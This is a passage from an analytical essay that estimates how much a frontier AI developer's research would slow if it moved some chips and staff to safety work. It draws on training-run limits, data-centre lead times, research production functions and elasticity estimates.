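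At this scale, neither limit prevents a cut in chips from slowing pretraining. The critical batch size limits how many chips a developer can usefully add. If the developer removes a tenth of its chips, each remaining chip has more text to process, and every update takes about 11 percent longer. Removing chips would barely slow training only if most of each update were spent waiting. With a hundred times as many chips, the calculations in this example would take 0.2 seconds, and waiting would still take up only a fifth of each update.

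### How long training runs last

Pretraining fills a large part of the development cycle. According to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips. A member of Epoch AI, commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that recent large runs, such as Llama 3, took up to 90 days. Small models take less time. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days of pretraining on at most 512 chips.

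Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and that frontier developers would reach that limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains the limit as a trade-off. A developer with a deadline can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and a run uses whatever was available when it began. A run of length T then achieves useful training proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together these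 give g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, so the longest sensible run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the limit would fall to under six months.

So the length of a run is largely a business decision. A developer that gives up a tenth of its pretraining chips can accept a 1.6-week delay, or stop on the original date with about a tenth less training and a slightly weaker model.

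### Long reinforcement-learning episodes

Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful behaviour more likely. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) found that this stage used the most compute, even on a single workstation, because every update requires several new attempts at each task.

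A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but it cannot split one attempt among more chips to finish it in a few seconds, because the model writes its answer one token at a time. If the model is using a computer, it also has to see the result of each action before choosing the next. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with sudoku, where several people can fill in an easy puzzle together, but each number in a hard one depends on the ones before it.

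They define a problem as inherently serial if the number of steps needed to solve it must grow quickly with the size of the problem, unless the number of processors becomes impossibly large. Under an assumption that most computer scientists accept, they prove that some problems involving a sequence of decisions are inherently serial. The result covers the hardest cases, and they acknowledge that many real examples may be easier and that an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough.

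The minimum time for post-training depends on how long the attempts last. If post-training needs 500 updates and the slowest attempts before each one last an hour, it takes at least 500 hours, or about three weeks. If they last four hours, it takes nearly 12 weeks, more than the eight in the worked schedule. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by cutting off slow attempts or by starting new ones before the old ones finish, although the model then learns partly from the behaviour of an earlier version of itself. Developers do not seem to publish how long their attempts last, so it is hard to say how close they are to this limit.

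A developer can probably give up chips with the least delay when attempts are long. If it can run only 900 attempts at a time instead of 1,000, an hour-long attempt still takes an hour. The developer can update the model on 900 results, which makes each update a little less reliable but no slower.

### Experiments that build on earlier ones

Researchers usually try an idea on a small model before they pay to test it on a large one. Epoch AI says in a note to an essay on the growth of compute that developers want to know how well an algorithm scales before they start a much larger run. Public measurements of how many rounds of this testing a frontier model goes through are hard to find.

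Suppose the 12 weeks of experiments consist of four rounds of three weeks, each based on the results of the one before. With a tenth fewer chips, the developer can drop the least promising tenth of the experiments in each round and still finish in 12 weeks, but it won't learn what those experiments would have shown. If a dropped experiment would have led to a useful improvement, the model will be slightly worse, or the researchers will need a fifth round.

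The batch-size research suggests that cost often prevents experiments from being run. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* did not study how the critical batch size changes with the amount of training text, because that would have meant repeating a costly set of experiments several times. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says that prohibitive costs have severely limited research on its subject. Most research groups have far fewer chips than a frontier developer, and more calendar time alone would not solve that shortage.

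With fewer researchers, designing each round and interpreting its results would take longer, but the runs themselves would not. AI agents may also shorten the thinking between runs. The runs would then take up a larger share of the total time, and research would move closer to the ceiling in Trammell's model.

### Data centres

The slowest steps in AI development happen outside the research teams. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that renting a modest number of chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a factory for advanced chips takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of chips around 2030 if its spending on compute had kept growing at its 2025 rate, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to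 delay that to about 2035.

Some builders have been faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Reaching full size can take longer. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, ranges from 1 to 3.6 years across sites.

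Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most of the United States, while the average wait for power is four years. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) reports that large transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive. Developers avoid some of this delay by having equipment ordered early. Chevron, for example, ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them.

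A wait of 128 weeks is longer than three of the 38-week cycles in the worked schedule, so a developer that starts a model today has to use chips that somebody planned for years ago. Moving some of those chips to safety does not delay the next data centre, because construction crews and transformer factories continue as before. But the developer cannot replace the chips quickly if none are available to rent. If it plans the safety share two years ahead, it can order extra chips in time.

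### How much of the cycle is serial?

Nobody outside the frontier developers has the data to measure this. Grouping the 38 weeks on the critical path by what would have to increase to speed up each week's work gives a rough answer. The lengths are guesses based on the limits above.

| Step | Limited by chips | Limited by people | Limited by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
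| Pretraining | 13 weeks | 1 week | none |
| Post-training | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Testing | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | 23 weeks | 9 weeks | 6 weeks |

On these guesses, a developer that moves 10 percent of its people into safety finishes about a week late, because staffing limits progress in only nine of the 38 weeks. Moving 10 percent of its chips causes a delay of about 2.6 weeks, and moving 10 percent of both causes a delay of about 3.6. If neither people nor chips limited progress for 18 of the weeks, rather than six, moving 10 percent of both would still cause a delay of about 2.2 weeks.

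The developer can reduce the delay by choosing which chips to move. Pretraining takes up more than a third of this schedule, but final training runs use a small part of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates their share at about 12 percent for the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video model, and says OpenAI's share is similar. A developer could leave the final run alone and take the whole 10 percent from its other chips, reducing their number by about 11 percent. The model would then be about 1.3 weeks late instead of 2.6. But many of those other chips are running experiments for later models, so part of the delay may shift to the next generation.

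## How much slower is research with fewer researchers?

In the 38-week schedule, a shortage of people limits progress for nine weeks. If speed fell in proportion to headcount, having a tenth fewer people would slow those nine weeks of work to nine tenths of the speed. That is probably too pessimistic, because twenty researchers seldom get twice as much done as ten. A group of twenty that loses two members should therefore lose less than a tenth of its output. Economists and software engineers have tried for decades to measure how much less, and their estimates differ widely.

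### The research production function

Economists who study growth usually describe research with an equation for how fast technology improves:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β represents how much harder progress gets as technology advances, which happens because people tend to find the easy ideas first. The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of people doing research at the same time.

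*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up technology in general, uses a λ of 0.75. At that value, 100 times as much research effort in a year makes progress only about 30 times faster. With the same exponent, a developer with 10 percent fewer researchers would progress about 7.6 percent more slowly (0.9^0.75 ≈ 0.924), if only the number of researchers matters.

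### Why λ is usually below 1

Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles everything that goes into making its product can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

People can avoid duplicating work by talking to one another, but that takes time too. A group of 20 has 190 pairs of people who might need to coordinate, and a group of 18 has 153. Cutting the group by a tenth therefore removes about a fifth of the pairs, and the people who remain spend less time coordinating.

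The slowdown also depends on which projects are dropped. A research lead who loses two of 20 people can drop the least promising projects and continue the rest, as long as the remaining 18 can do the important work.

Adding researchers may also bring diminishing returns because the most able people tend to go into research first, so average ability falls as a field grows. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argued this in 2024, and they attribute about half of the apparent diminishing returns to it. The effect of a developer moving staff to safety therefore depends on whether the people who move are typical or among the weakest. If falling ability accounts for half of the gap between an exponent of 0.75 and 1, the exponent for researchers of equal ability is about 0.875, and losing a tenth of them at random reduces research effort by 8.8 percent instead of 7.6.

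### Why λ is hard to measure

Decades of data on researchers and technology are little help in estimating λ, because a low λ and a high β have similar effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses long-run figures for the whole economy in which the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology improves by 1.25 percent a year. In steady growth, technology improves at λ/β times the growth rate of researchers, so λ/β must be about 0.31. A λ of 1 fits if β is 3.2, a λ of 0.75 fits if β is 2.4, and a λ of 0.25 fits if β is 0.8. All three pairs produce the same history, but if a tenth of the researchers left tomorrow, research effort would fall by 10 percent with the first pair, 7.6 percent with the second and 2.6 percent with the third.

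Published estimates vary widely. In 1993, Samuel Kortum compared American patents with R&D spending and reported elasticities between 0.1 and 0.6. Charles Jones and John Williams found some evidence for a value above 0.5 in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000). In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on λ, and mentioned a model in which it could exceed 1 because researchers benefit from having more colleagues.

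The value of 3/4 has a weaker basis than its frequent use suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* took it from Bloom and colleagues, who used a λ of 1 in their main calculations and tried 3/4 only to check that their results held. They had two good reasons not to worry about the exact number. They wanted to know whether research was getting less productive over time, and a lower λ would change the size of that decline but not its direction. They also measured research by spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to less talented (and so presumably lower-paid) researchers. Neither reason helps in estimating the effect of losing a tenth of a research staff.

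Bloom and colleagues also expected λ to be lower in the short run, because duplication and a shortage of talent would hurt more if a country tried to double its research within a year than if it did so gradually. These estimates all describe industries or whole economies, where rival companies repeat each other's work because they keep it hidden. Teams inside one company can see each other's results, which should reduce duplication, but they also have to coordinate more closely because they are building a single product. Evidence from individual projects is closer to an AI developer's situation.

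### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress that month, and seven person-months of work remain for five people in the last month. They also have to divide the work again and test it for longer, so Brooks expected the project to finish about as late as it would have with the original three.

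Brooks's law doesn't always hold. Tarek Abdel-Hamid simulated software projects in the late 1980s and found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but only sometimes made it later. Whether it delays the project depends largely on how early the new people join.

When people leave a project, the remaining staff have to learn what their colleagues were doing, which takes time, as training newcomers does. Brooks's law therefore doesn't mean that a project speeds up when people leave. A developer that moves ten people to safety in the middle of a training run will probably lose more in the next few months than one would estimate from λ, and hiring ten replacements at once may add to the loss. It would lose less by moving them after one project ends and before the next begins.

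### What it costs to go faster

Economists have studied the same problem as a trade-off between time and money. Frederic Scherer explained in 1966 why finishing a development project sooner usually costs more. A company in a hurry pursues several approaches at once because it can't wait to see which one works. It starts later steps before earlier ones have finished, and has to redo some of the work. It also adds staff who each contribute less than the ones before. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues (1971) asked American companies in chemicals, electronics and machinery how the cost of about thirty innovations would have changed with the schedule. The companies' cost estimates rose more and more steeply as the schedule got shorter. Samuel Graves reviewed such studies in 1989 and estimated that cutting the time by 1 percent typically raises the cost by 1 to 2 percent.

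These figures imply an exponent if most of the money pays for people, because cost is then team size multiplied by the time the team works. If saving 1 percent of the time adds e percent to the cost, the exponent (the elasticity of speed with respect to team size) is 1/(1 + e). Graves's range gives an exponent between 0.33 and 0.5, well below 0.75.

Software planning formulas include similar trade-offs. Lawrence Putnam, working from US Army software projects in the 1970s, concluded that the effort needed for a program of a given size is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the schedule. Halving the schedule would take 16 times the effort in half the time, and so 32 times as many people. This implies that the elasticity of speed with respect to staff is 0.2, so a tenth fewer people would need only about 2 percent more time. Later researchers who tested the formula on commercial projects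 had trouble finding such an extreme trade-off.

Barry Boehm's COCOMO II, a widely used model from 2000 for estimating software projects, treats speeding up and slowing down differently. Finishing in 75 percent of the normal time takes 43 percent more effort, so the team must be 1.9 times as large, which implies an elasticity of about 0.45. But taking 30 percent longer than normal saves no effort. A team that starts at its normal size and loses a tenth of its members therefore needs 11 percent more time, as if the work divided perfectly.

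The effect of losing people depends on how crowded the project already was. A developer in a race has probably hired well past the cheapest team size to save time, so the last few people contribute little. At COCOMO II's elasticity of 0.45, a tenth fewer people would add about 5 percent to its schedule. If a shortage of researchers keeps a developer from hiring as many as it wants, its team may be nearer the cheapest size, and the slowdown would be closer to proportional.

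### Open-source teams

Two groups of researchers used the public records of open-source software projects to measure the effect of team size, and they reached opposite conclusions. These records should be well suited to the question because they show who changed what and when.

Didier Sornette, Thomas Maillart and Giacomo Ghezzi (2014) counted code contributions to 164 projects over periods of a few days. Output rose with the number of active contributors to the power of about 4/3, so two people together produced as much as about two and a half working separately. Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer (2016) instead measured how much text each change altered, using more than 580,000 changes by about 30,000 developers in 58 projects. They found that developers in larger teams each produced less. They linked this to coordination, since people in larger teams more often had to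 edit code somebody else had written.

Sornette's result is hard to apply to staffing because volunteers choose when to take part. An upcoming release or an exciting new feature attracts more people to a project that week, and each of them may also do more. The number of contributors and the output per contributor would then rise together even if neither caused the other. So a company that assigns people to projects can't assume that moving 10 percent of them will reduce output by 13 percent, as an exponent of 4/3 implies. Scholtes's measure seems better, though people can edit more text without doing more useful work. In 2022, several members of his group revisited the question with a larger collection of projects and traced much of the disagreement to how researchers measure productivity.

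### SlowCorp

None of these studies looked at a frontier AI developer, and no such company appears to have published an experiment in which it varied the size of its research teams, so forecasters have had to use judgment. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by the research nonprofit Forethought, models how quickly AI might improve itself. It sets λ at 0.6 and notes that its authors know of no good evidence for that value. It then multiplies λ by 0.5, because it attributes half of the progress in AI software to people's thinking and half to experiment compute. This gives an exponent of 0.3 on the number of researchers when the supply of chips stays fixed, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6.

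In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and his co-author Lifland try to estimate the same quantity with a thought experiment. They imagine a future AI company, NormalCorp, with 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work. A second company, SlowCorp, has 800 people, none better than NormalCorp's median, and only a week. It has 500 million chips, so both companies use the same total compute. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all that SlowCorp achieved in its week.

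The comparison is meant to make people consider the opposite change. AutomatedCorp, which represents a company where AI has taken over the research, has 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years, again with the same total compute. Greenblatt argues that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped should expect AutomatedCorp to be far ahead of NormalCorp. He thinks it would be at least 10 times as fast, and probably about 20 times.

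He made the increase in headcount larger than the decrease, 50 times instead of five, to allow for the difficulty of putting so many people to work. This is roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so either change in headcount changes the useful work by a factor of about three. Both numbers are assumptions, but the pattern resembles COCOMO II's, in which shrinking a team has a larger effect than enlarging it.

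The thought experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much a company would slow down if it lost people but kept its chips. NormalCorp has 50 times as long to think as SlowCorp, and at a λ of 0.7 its larger staff provides about three times as much effective labour. Ignoring the difference in talent, NormalCorp has about 155 times as much labour in total and makes 10 times as much progress, which implies an exponent of about 0.46 on labour. Multiplying this by λ gives an exponent of about 0.32 on headcount, close to Forethought's 0.3. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, since the people who made the two sets of guesses know each other's work.

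One of several objections on the forum version of the post was that AI companies have adapted their methods to their current number of chips per researcher. SlowCorp wouldn't know how to use 625,000 chips per researcher, so it would do terribly at first. If the field had developed with that many chips and so few people, it would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. On this view, a good part of SlowCorp's handicap would come from how sudden the change is. This matters for safety staffing because a company that plans for a smaller capability staff can adjust its methods in advance.

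Another reader thought poor coordination would waste more of the work of AutomatedCorp's staff than Greenblatt allowed, because a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt replied that the harshest exponent he had heard of was 0.4, which he believed came from studies of software engineering. (Kortum's lower estimates and Putnam's formula are harsher still.) Even at 0.4, he noted, 50 times as many workers would be worth about five times the speed. A longer argument concerned whether the scarce input is total compute or the number of experiments a company can run at close to full size. The answer affects how far people can make up for missing chips.

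### Coders and research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, divides research labour into two kinds in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Coding labour determines how quickly a company can set up experiments, while "research taste" is the ability to choose research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. The project estimates that 100 times as much parallel coding labour would only about double research effort. Its model takes roughly the square root of the number of coders, which turns a hundredfold increase into a tenfold one, and a shortage of experiment compute then reduces that to about twofold.

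If a hundredfold increase in coders doubles the pace of research, the exponent is 0.15. Lifland has suggested using a tripling instead, to allow for people who do research as well as code, which would make the exponent about 0.24. The project says many of the values in its model are intuitive guesses. Averaging over a hundredfold increase may understate how much a small cut would slow research, because the first extra coders should help more than the last.

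A calculation by METR (2026) shows that the size of the slowdown depends heavily on the supply of chips. METR assumes that researchers spend half their time coding, and that AI multiplies the code they produce by eight without helping with anything else. Their output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. By the same formula, a tenth less code would reduce their output by about 5 percent, three times the loss implied by the AI Futures figure. But METR's calculation covers only what researchers produce, not whether there are enough chips to test it.

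The table applies these exponents to a developer that moves a tenth or a third of its researchers to safety.

| Basis | Exponent | Effort lost, 10 percent fewer | Effort lost, one third fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, main calculations | 1 | 10 percent | 33 percent |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 7.6 percent | 26 percent |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, headcount alone | 0.7 | 7.1 percent | 25 percent |
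| Greenblatt and Lifland, chips unchanged | 0.32 | 3.3 percent | 12 percent |
| Forethought, chips unchanged | 0.3 | 3.1 percent | 11 percent |
| AI Futures Project, coders only | 0.15 | 1.6 percent | 6 percent |

The lower rows fit better when a developer moves people but leaves the chips with its capability teams. They suggest that moving a tenth of the staff would reduce research effort by perhaps 2 to 4 percent. More academic work supports the upper rows, but they are calculated with researchers as the only input, and people at a frontier developer spend much of their time preparing work for chips. The loss will be larger if the people who move take their usual share of experiment compute with them. The figures for moving a third of the staff are less certain, because an exponent that fits a small cut may not fit a large one.

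### Losing the best people

Researchers aren't interchangeable, although every exponent in the table depends on assuming they are. If a safety team recruits one engineer from a group of 50, the group loses 2 percent of its people. But if that engineer is the only one who understands why training runs keep crashing, the next run may have to wait until somebody else works it out. The loss then has little to do with λ, because work that the rest of the project depends on has stopped.

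Research taste has a similar effect even when nobody is irreplaceable, because when chips are scarce, progress depends a lot on who decides how to use them. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought AI labour could get significantly more insight from limited compute by choosing and designing experiments better, and the same should be true of people. The AI Futures model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and calculates research effort by multiplying a company's average taste by the speed of its experiments.

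On those assumptions, if a company of 1,000 researchers lost its best ten, its average taste, and so its research effort, would fall by about 2 percent. That is slightly more than the loss shown in the table for moving 100 coders. Losing the best 100 would reduce research effort by about 11 percent. But the averaging is crude. It implies that a company would speed up by 6 percent if it got rid of its 100 worst researchers, which makes sense only if those people were wasting chips that better researchers could have used. It also probably understates the importance of the very best researchers, who often set the direction for everyone else.

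Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares what happened to German university departments when the Nazi government dismissed scientists and when Allied bombs destroyed buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations and did damage that lasted for decades, while losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Losing star scientists did much more harm than losing others, partly because stars had attracted other good scientists. University science in the 1930s needed far less equipment than AI research does, so the comparison between people and buildings may not apply to people and chips, but the finding about stars seems more likely to apply to AI research.

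Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2010 study of 112 leading life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published 5 to 8 percent less from then on, after adjusting for quality. In a later, larger study, Azoulay and colleagues found that after a leading scientist died, outsiders began to publish more in that scientist's field, often with new ideas. An AI company might see some of that benefit if a departure gives other people room to try a different approach. It should also lose less than a university department did, because a researcher who moves to the safety team can still answer questions.

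## How much slower is research with less compute?

A developer should expect to lose more speed by moving a tenth of its chips to safety work than by moving a tenth of its staff. A researcher who joins a safety team can still answer a former colleague's questions, but a chip running safety experiments usually does nothing for capability research. In the 38-week schedule, a shortage of chips also limits progress for 23 weeks, compared with nine for a shortage of people. The size of the difference depends on what the chips were doing and how well researchers can manage without them.

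### Where the compute goes

AI developers spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, is that researchers often need a lot of chips to test whether an improvement found on a small model also works on a large one. Developers also use R&D compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

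| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

OpenAI's final training runs used about 10 percent of its R&D compute in 2024. A developer with the same split that gave 10 percent to safety would have to take most of it from experiments and other research, because no developer would give up its final runs.

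The table shows shares of money, not computation. Denain and Wu point out that chips do less useful work during experiments, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs or while researchers look for bugs. A developer with fewer chips might make up for some of the shortfall by scheduling them better.

Serving customers takes a large part of the rest. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so R&D was about 60 percent of the total. The R&D share was about 79 percent at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai, both of which had far less revenue.

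These figures are already somewhat out of date, because AI agents now use more of the research compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a July 2026 announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much developers spend on such agents.

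### Substitutes and complements

Researchers who are short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run. People and chips are substitutes if that works well, but complements if every idea needs a large test no matter how clever its inventor is.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily workers and compute can replace each other. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the cheapest mix uses σ percent more compute per worker. Workers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, companies need them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver per car.

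Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which σ is the same for every mix of inputs:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ sets the relative importance of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek in one year. They assumed that each company bought the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do, which let them estimate σ by comparing compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to compute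 prices leads a company to use about 28 percent more compute per employee.

But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second version, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier model is informative enough, x is 1,000. Chips became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If people could easily replace experiments, companies should have shifted their spending from experiments to staff. Instead, the share of spending that went to wages fell, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate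 is statistically no different from zero, the value at which research uses staff and experiments in fixed proportions.

### What each result implies for a safety share

Elasticities of 2.58 and zero describe very different kinds of research, but they imply surprisingly similar losses when a developer moves a small share of its chips. The table below uses the formula to calculate how much research effort falls, before any parallelization penalty, for a developer that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute and has chosen its mix of inputs well.

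| σ | 10 percent fewer chips | 10 percent fewer staff | One third fewer chips | One third fewer staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6.7 percent | 3.4 percent | 23 percent | 12 percent |
| 1 | 6.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 24 percent | 13 percent |
| 0 | 10 percent | 10 percent | 33 percent | 33 percent |

For a small cut, the loss depends mainly on the input's share of the budget, unless σ is close to zero. The value of σ matters far more for Whitfill and Wu's question of what would happen if AI multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same. Research effort could keep rising without limit if σ were 2.58, but the extra researchers would add nothing if it were zero.

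The bottom row assumes that the developer has exactly as many people as its chips can support. If chips were short, some researchers would be waiting for compute, so moving a tenth of the staff to safety might not slow research at all, while moving a tenth of the chips would still slow it by 10 percent. Supply was tight and rental prices were rising in 2026, so a developer could well have been short of chips. For a developer with spare chips and too few people, moving staff would slow research more than moving chips.

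The near-frontier version counts experiments relative to the size of the final training run. A developer that loses a tenth of its compute can therefore shrink its experiments and its final run by a tenth each and still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Its research continues at full speed, but its final model is slightly less trained. If it keeps the final run at full size instead, the whole cut comes from its other chips, and it can run about 11 percent fewer experiments.

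### How good is the evidence?

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of R&D as on final training runs. The ratios presumably differ because the press report's training figure includes much of what Denain and Wu count as experiments.

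Getting the level wrong would bias σ only if the ratio had changed, and it probably has. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes developers building data centres faster than they enlarged their training runs, which leaves more compute for experiments relative to each run.

The fixed ratio of research to training compute weakens the near-frontier result most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Research compute in Whitfill and Wu's data is training compute divided by three, and the near-frontier version already controls for training compute. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on how headcount varied with prices and training compute, not on how many experiments the companies ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed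 a lot.

The other data have problems too, since headcounts include staff who do no research and many wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, the raw-compute estimate fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 1.

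One good argument against the raw-compute version is that the estimate of σ dropped from 2.58 to about zero after controlling for training compute. If that version were correct, the control should have made no difference. The drop suggests that the size of frontier models matters for research, but it doesn't show that the near-frontier version is right, since both versions could be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says only that experiment compute "could be a strong complement to research labor". The best test would be for a developer to give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers,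 twice the compute, or both, which would be much cheaper. No frontier developer appears to have published results from either method.

### Estimates from budgets and from researchers

Another way to estimate how much a company's research depends on compute is to look at its budget. If an extra dollar spent on compute produced more progress than an extra dollar spent on researchers, a sensible company would buy more compute until an extra dollar produced the same progress either way. At that point, the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute equals compute's share of the research budget.

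Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share at 59 to 75 percent for OpenAI and used 0.67 as the elasticity. Other companies have similar shares. R&D compute makes up about 75 percent of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at MiniMax and about 72 percent at Z.ai. At Anthropic it was 59 percent in 2025, counting all non-compute expenses as staff. These shares are rough because they include final training runs and people who do no research.

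The method assumes that a company can buy as many chips and hire as many researchers as it wants at the going price. If it can't get enough chips, losing some will slow its research more than their share of the budget suggests. Cunningham and colleagues note that spending still reveals what a company believes each input is worth, even if the company is mistaken.

The AI Futures Project instead relies on researchers' judgement, drawn from interviews and surveys. It assumes that 10 times as much experiment compute would produce about 2.5 times the research effort. This gives an exponent of about 0.4, so 10 percent fewer chips would reduce research effort by about 4 percent.

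The two estimates are closer than they look, because the budget method leaves out the parallelization penalty. It measures only how much people and chips each contribute to their combined total. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 by Forethought's λ of 0.6 to account for the penalty gives 0.4, the same as the AI Futures figure. That λ is a guess, so the match shows only that the estimates are compatible.

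| Basis | Exponent on experiment compute | Effort lost, 10 percent fewer chips | Effort lost, one third fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, no spare chips | 1 | 10 percent | 33 percent |
| Ho and Whitfill, no parallelization penalty | 0.67 | 6.8 percent | 24 percent |
| Gan's baseline | 0.5 | 5.1 percent | 18 percent |
| AI Futures Project | 0.4 | 4.1 percent | 15 percent |

Moving a tenth of a developer's experiment compute to safety would probably slow its research by 4 to 7 percent, compared with perhaps 2 to 4 percent for moving a tenth of its staff. The AI Futures figure may be slightly low for estimating this loss because, like the project's figure for coders, it is an average over a large increase.

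### What happens if compute stops growing?

The AI Futures Project has also used its model to estimate how much a compute freeze would slow AI progress. With one member's parameter values, AI that fully automates coding arrives in 2030. If experiment and training compute both stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, so progress that would have taken three years takes 12.

The project estimates that experiment compute grows about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030, while the human workforce grows twofold, slowing to 1.5-fold. Combining these rates with its estimates of how much each input helps, it attributes about 70 percent of the growth in research effort to compute. A freeze removes that 70 percent. Algorithmic progress doesn't slow immediately, because researchers keep the chips they have, but it averages about half its normal speed over the following 12 years.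 Training runs also stop getting larger. If larger runs normally account for half of all progress, only about a quarter of normal progress remains.

The delay depends heavily on when the freeze begins. If it begins in 2029 instead, automated coding arrives in March 2031, about a year late, because by 2029 the developer has more chips and less work left.

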